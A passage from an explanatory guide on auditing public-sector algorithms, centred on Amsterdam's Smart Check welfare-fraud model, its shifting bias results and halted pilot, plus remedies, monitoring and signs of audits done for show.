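| Effect on people | Tenants whose urgent requests it ranked too low waited a median of 19 days instead of 4 |
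| Likely cause | Clerks' one-line notes leave out details that written requests include |
| Who acts | The head of the phone desk changes the notes, and the vendor changes how the software ranks short requests |
| Deadline | 30 days for the notes, 90 days for the software |
| Until then | A clerk reads every phoned request that the software ranks as non-urgent |
| Check | The team repeats the test on 80 new requests |

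The check uses new requests because the vendor could adjust the software to rank the old ones correctly without fixing the fault.

The developer should hear about faults that would affect all its customers, and the deployer about those that come from its own settings, staff or rules. A regulator should hear about possible breaches of the law, and about serious harms that neither organisation will fix. Each resulting task needs a named person with the authority and money to do it. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a commentary on an AI safety law, argues that findings must reach someone with both expertise and authority, and that confidentiality agreements should not keep them from regulators.

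The organisation should also have to reply to the findings. In October 2023, Amsterdam's audit office sent the city's executive a draft report on how the city managed its algorithms. The City of Amsterdam gave a formal written response a week later, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). The housing office could answer each finding by accepting it, rejecting it with reasons, or asking for a set amount of extra time. The auditor can then publish the answers next to the findings, so that tenants see both.

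### Remedies besides changing the model

An auditor who has examined only the model can recommend little except a better model. More remedies become available once the audit includes the setting:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Change the model | A developer adds recordings of Black speakers to a speech recogniser's training data |
| Change the target | A hospital selects patients by predicted health instead of predicted cost |
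| Change staff procedure | Clerks ask every caller the same four questions about a fault |
| Change the population served | An agency stops using a fraud test on groups in which fraud is very rare |
| Change the appeal route | A tax authority waits for the outcome of an appeal before it reclaims money |
| Do not deploy, or withdraw | A city goes back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate |

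These remedies can be as effective as a technical one. If the agency whose test wrongly flags 495 people out of 10,000 stops their benefits immediately, all 495 lose money. If it instead gives people four weeks to reply, and 80% of those wrongly flagged clear up the mistake in time, 99 lose money. To get the same result by improving the model, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%.

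The appeal route probably doesn't help some of the 99 who don't reply, because they are ill, can't read the letter or have moved. The agency could phone everyone who doesn't reply before it stops a payment. Appeals may also do little to make a system acceptable. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

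### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the software could spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project and draws on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper *Trouw* and the investigative newsroom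 Lighthouse Reports.

The city took unusual care. Its data scientists chose a model whose predictions people can trace and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry on the system, the city also carried out data protection and human rights assessments and trained staff not to trust the software too much. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

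The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the project. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. After hearing its comments, they reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. The members were still opposed after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that the software was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought the group was too emotional ever to agree.

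### Four ways to count Smart Check's errors

The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |
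| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The second row makes the model look harsher on Dutch applicants, and the other three make it look harsher on non-Dutch ones. The rows are linked, because

share of all applicants flagged wrongly = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong.

For non-Dutch applicants, this is 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%.

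The city chose to equalise the third row, so that each group would bear the same burden of unjustified investigations. That choice is reasonable, but it can leave people with nothing worth investigating more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing worth investigating. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. It would meet the city's definition of fairness, but a Dutch applicant with nothing worth investigating would have a 28% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one 37%. These figures depend on investigators' judgement of what was worth investigating, which the city admitted was subjective.

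By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that their errors fell more often on women and Dutch nationals.

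To correct the model, the data scientists gave less weight in training to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made significant errors, and more weight to similar cases among Western applicants. This removed most of the gap by nationality, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

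### The pilot and the decision to stop

In a 2023 pilot, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The city's register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to flag Dutch nationals wrongly than other applicants, and 22% more likely to flag women wrongly than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and it flagged more people than they had. One likely reason for the extra flags is that investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold for a flag was too low.

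De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But at the end of November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The pilot was too small to measure a gap of this size well. Suppose it had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women (a rate 22% higher). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The city would have needed about 2,000 men and 2,000 women for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At the pilot's pace, 12 more months would probably have been enough, but more people would have been flagged for investigation by a model that the city already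 had reason to distrust.

### What the case shows about auditing

On a favourable reading, careful auditing worked. The city found the faults, stopped after a few months and let outsiders check its figures. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists sent tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Other cities could use this method, although the journalists had to trust the totals and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

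The city could have found the same faults with less risk to applicants. After the corrected model looked fair on old applications, the city could have had it score new ones in the background while caseworkers continued to screen them. Investigators could then have checked a random sample of the new applications, including some that neither the model nor the caseworkers had flagged. Lighthouse Reports says the city also lost the ability to compare the model with caseworkers, because the model replaced their screening during the pilot.

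The audit did less to fix the process that Smart Check would have replaced. Caseworkers are screening applications again, although the city's own analysis found that they wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by either result and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

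Others conclude that no audit could have rescued the project because its purpose was wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to using past data to judge what individual people will do. The pilot doesn't settle whether the purpose was wrong. If the model had been accurate and fair, de Zwart and the Participation Council would probably still have opposed it, and their reasons would have been no stronger or weaker. The Participation Council had sent its letter two months before the city had any bias results. The city had to decide on other grounds whether the purpose was acceptable, but its elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

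It is also possible that only this model failed. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, and a larger training set might have helped, but neither would necessarily have removed the bias. One failed pilot is enough to show that a correction that works on past applications may fail on new ones, but not whether a better model was possible.

The city still uses algorithms for low-income residents. One, listed in the Algorithm Register as the *Discharge advice tool*, has been in use since July 2025 and selects applications that qualify for relief from municipal taxes. An applicant it wrongly passes over may wait longer for a decision, but the tool does not select anyone for a fraud investigation. De Zwart would go further and have the city look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

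### Do audits change what organisations do?

Some audits have clearly led to changes in AI systems or their use. The 2018 study *Gender Shades* found that IBM's software misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women about 35% of the time and of lighter-skinned men about 1% of the time. Birhane and colleagues credit the study with meaningful improvements to products in use. They also report that the makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, a well-known image collection, withdrew it after an audit. In Britain, the non-profit law firm Foxglove helped overturn the use of an algorithm that graded school-leaving exams. Verma and colleagues report that Twitter stopped using its cropping software for most image previews.

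In a case similar to Smart Check, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a simple set of rules from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students' grants to check. DUO gave outside auditors data and documents, and they found that the rules had a discriminatory effect. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the audit, and Verma and colleagues say the findings led to redress for the affected students.

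These are the cases that researchers remember, so we can't tell from them how often audits succeed. Birhane and colleagues found that the effects of academic audits were often unclear, partly because changes may come years later. The most visible changes tended to follow audits that publicly named their target and drew attention from the press, campaigners or regulators. This may be partly because researchers and reporters choose the worst systems to name.

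For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 auditors from 24 organisations and classified 390 auditing tools, including software, checklists and other resources. They counted 184 tools for setting or managing standards and 116 for measuring performance, but only 13 for pressing for change and two for communicating results. They also found no public registry of audit reports.

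The count doesn't measure how much effort goes into each task. A campaigner may need a phone and a good lawyer more than a special tool. The search also covered mostly English-language resources from Western organisations. But the interviews support the same conclusion. One auditor said "it should be as important to design the consequences and penalties" as the audit itself. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that auditors publish concrete demands, such as a recall or a product update, because earlier research found that such demands strongly affect how companies respond.

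*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) notes that this description of an audit's stages has a related gap, because no stage corresponds neatly to updating the AI system. An auditor can therefore complete every stage before anyone has fixed anything.

Newer evidence mostly concerns the quality of audits and whether organisations heed warnings. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the yearly audits that EU law requires of large online platforms and found that they diverge from established good practice. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* describes a Dutch pilot that used an algorithm to decide where refugees should live. The pilot went ahead even though an independent report had warned of "a high risk of discrimination" because some variables were clearly related to ethnicity. Amsterdam stopped after a similar warning, but it also had results from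 real applications and an official who expected to answer for them in public.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). One such tool could be a legal duty to fix the problems an audit finds. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes another, compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to assess risks properly. But insurers would care most about harms that lead to claims, and a tenant who waits two extra weeks for a repair is unlikely to file one.

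### Audits as false reassurance

Some critics think audits can make matters worse. *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that a completed audit makes a system look certified as fair, and that officials can then use the audit to deflect further questions. The AI Now Institute warns that audits risk entrenching the power of technology companies and drawing attention away from structural responses. It also objects that audits place the main burden of holding companies to account on those with the fewest resources.

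An audit can mislead even when the auditor follows the rules. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) studied standards for auditing software that interprets DNA evidence. It describes how a loosely designed standard can lend credibility to audits that comply with it but don't achieve what its creators intended.

Smart Check gives the critics some support. Approval from Deloitte and other reviewers helped the project continue despite the Participation Council's objections. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether profiling was justified at all. She also recalled discussing with a colleague other ways the city could have spent the money, such as on more staff to contact residents in person.

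But people who want to stop a system usually need evidence too. Groot Wassink cited bias when he ended Smart Check, and that decision would have been harder to defend without the test results. Without an audit, the city might have introduced the software with its faults, or kept using caseworkers without learning that their decisions had faults too.

This reply doesn't work for someone who thinks the state should never score welfare applicants for suspicion. They don't need an error rate to object, and an official should not make them wait for one. The question of whether the purpose is acceptable should therefore come before the tests, perhaps through Ragnedda and Ruiu's power test. If the answer is no, the city saves the cost of the audit. If it is yes, the contract should still allow the auditor to recommend against deployment, and the auditor should state in the report that good test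 results don't justify the purpose.

### Monitoring and complaints

A system and the people who use it can both change after an audit. *Data Patching* (2026) notes that findings may no longer apply once someone updates or reconfigures a system. The gap between men and women in Barcelona narrowed greatly over five years, even without a known update. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that most audits are still one-offs, although researchers have long recommended repeating them.

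Vadlamani and colleagues suggest treating monitoring as a statistical problem. The organisation sets a limit, such as a maximum error rate, and keeps estimating the chance that the system has crossed it. Suppose the housing office's surveyor checks 200 random requests a month, and the software normally ranks 10% of them wrongly. The office investigates whenever the surveyor finds 30 or more errors. If the error rate is still 10%, this happens in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate doubles to 20%, the office has about a 97% chance of noticing in the first month. But if the rate rises only to 13%, the check will catch it in about one month in four, so the office should also look at the trend over several months.

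The sample has to include requests that the software ranked as non-urgent, or nobody will see the dangerous faults the software missed. The office should also break the results down by group, such as phoned and written requests, which requires a larger sample.

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, though they don't show how common those problems are. Tenants may not know that software ranks their requests, so the office should tell them. It should also accept complaints by phone and record the cause of each one so that staff can spot patterns. The office could make test complaints too, because when auditors phoned test complaints in to New York City's helpline, most never reached the right agency.

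### When to audit again

The office doesn't need to repeat the whole audit after every small update. It can rerun the fixed set of 200 requests for a new version and save a fuller audit for larger changes:

- The vendor replaces the underlying model, or the office changes what the software predicts.
- The office uses the software for a new purpose or a new group of tenants.
- Staff start to rely on the ranking differently, for example because the office has cut the number of clerks.
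- Monitoring crosses its limit, or several tenants report the same kind of harm.
- A serious injury occurs that the software may have contributed to.
- A set period, such as two years, has passed since the last full audit.

The last item matters because slow changes may not trigger any of the others. The office should also keep the old test data, code and settings. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, which made the results harder to compare.

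### Signs that an audit was for show

A reader can often judge from the report whether the organisation wanted to learn anything. These are warning signs:

- The organisation chose the measures after it had seen the results. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) warns that companies may audit only the metrics on which they do well.
- The contract ruled out any recommendation to withdraw the system.
- The report doesn't give the version tested, the dates or the records the auditor could not see.
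- Affected people gave their views after the organisation had already made its decision.
- No finding has a named person, a deadline or a later check.
- The organisation advertises the audit but won't publish it.

None of these signs proves bad faith. A small organisation may not know how to write a good report, and some findings have to stay private for a while for security reasons. But several signs together are a good reason not to rely on the audit.

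For Smart Check, the city chose its measure of fairness before the pilot, released the code and acted on a bad result. But it was slower to update its public register. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes the model as fairer and more effective than caseworkers.
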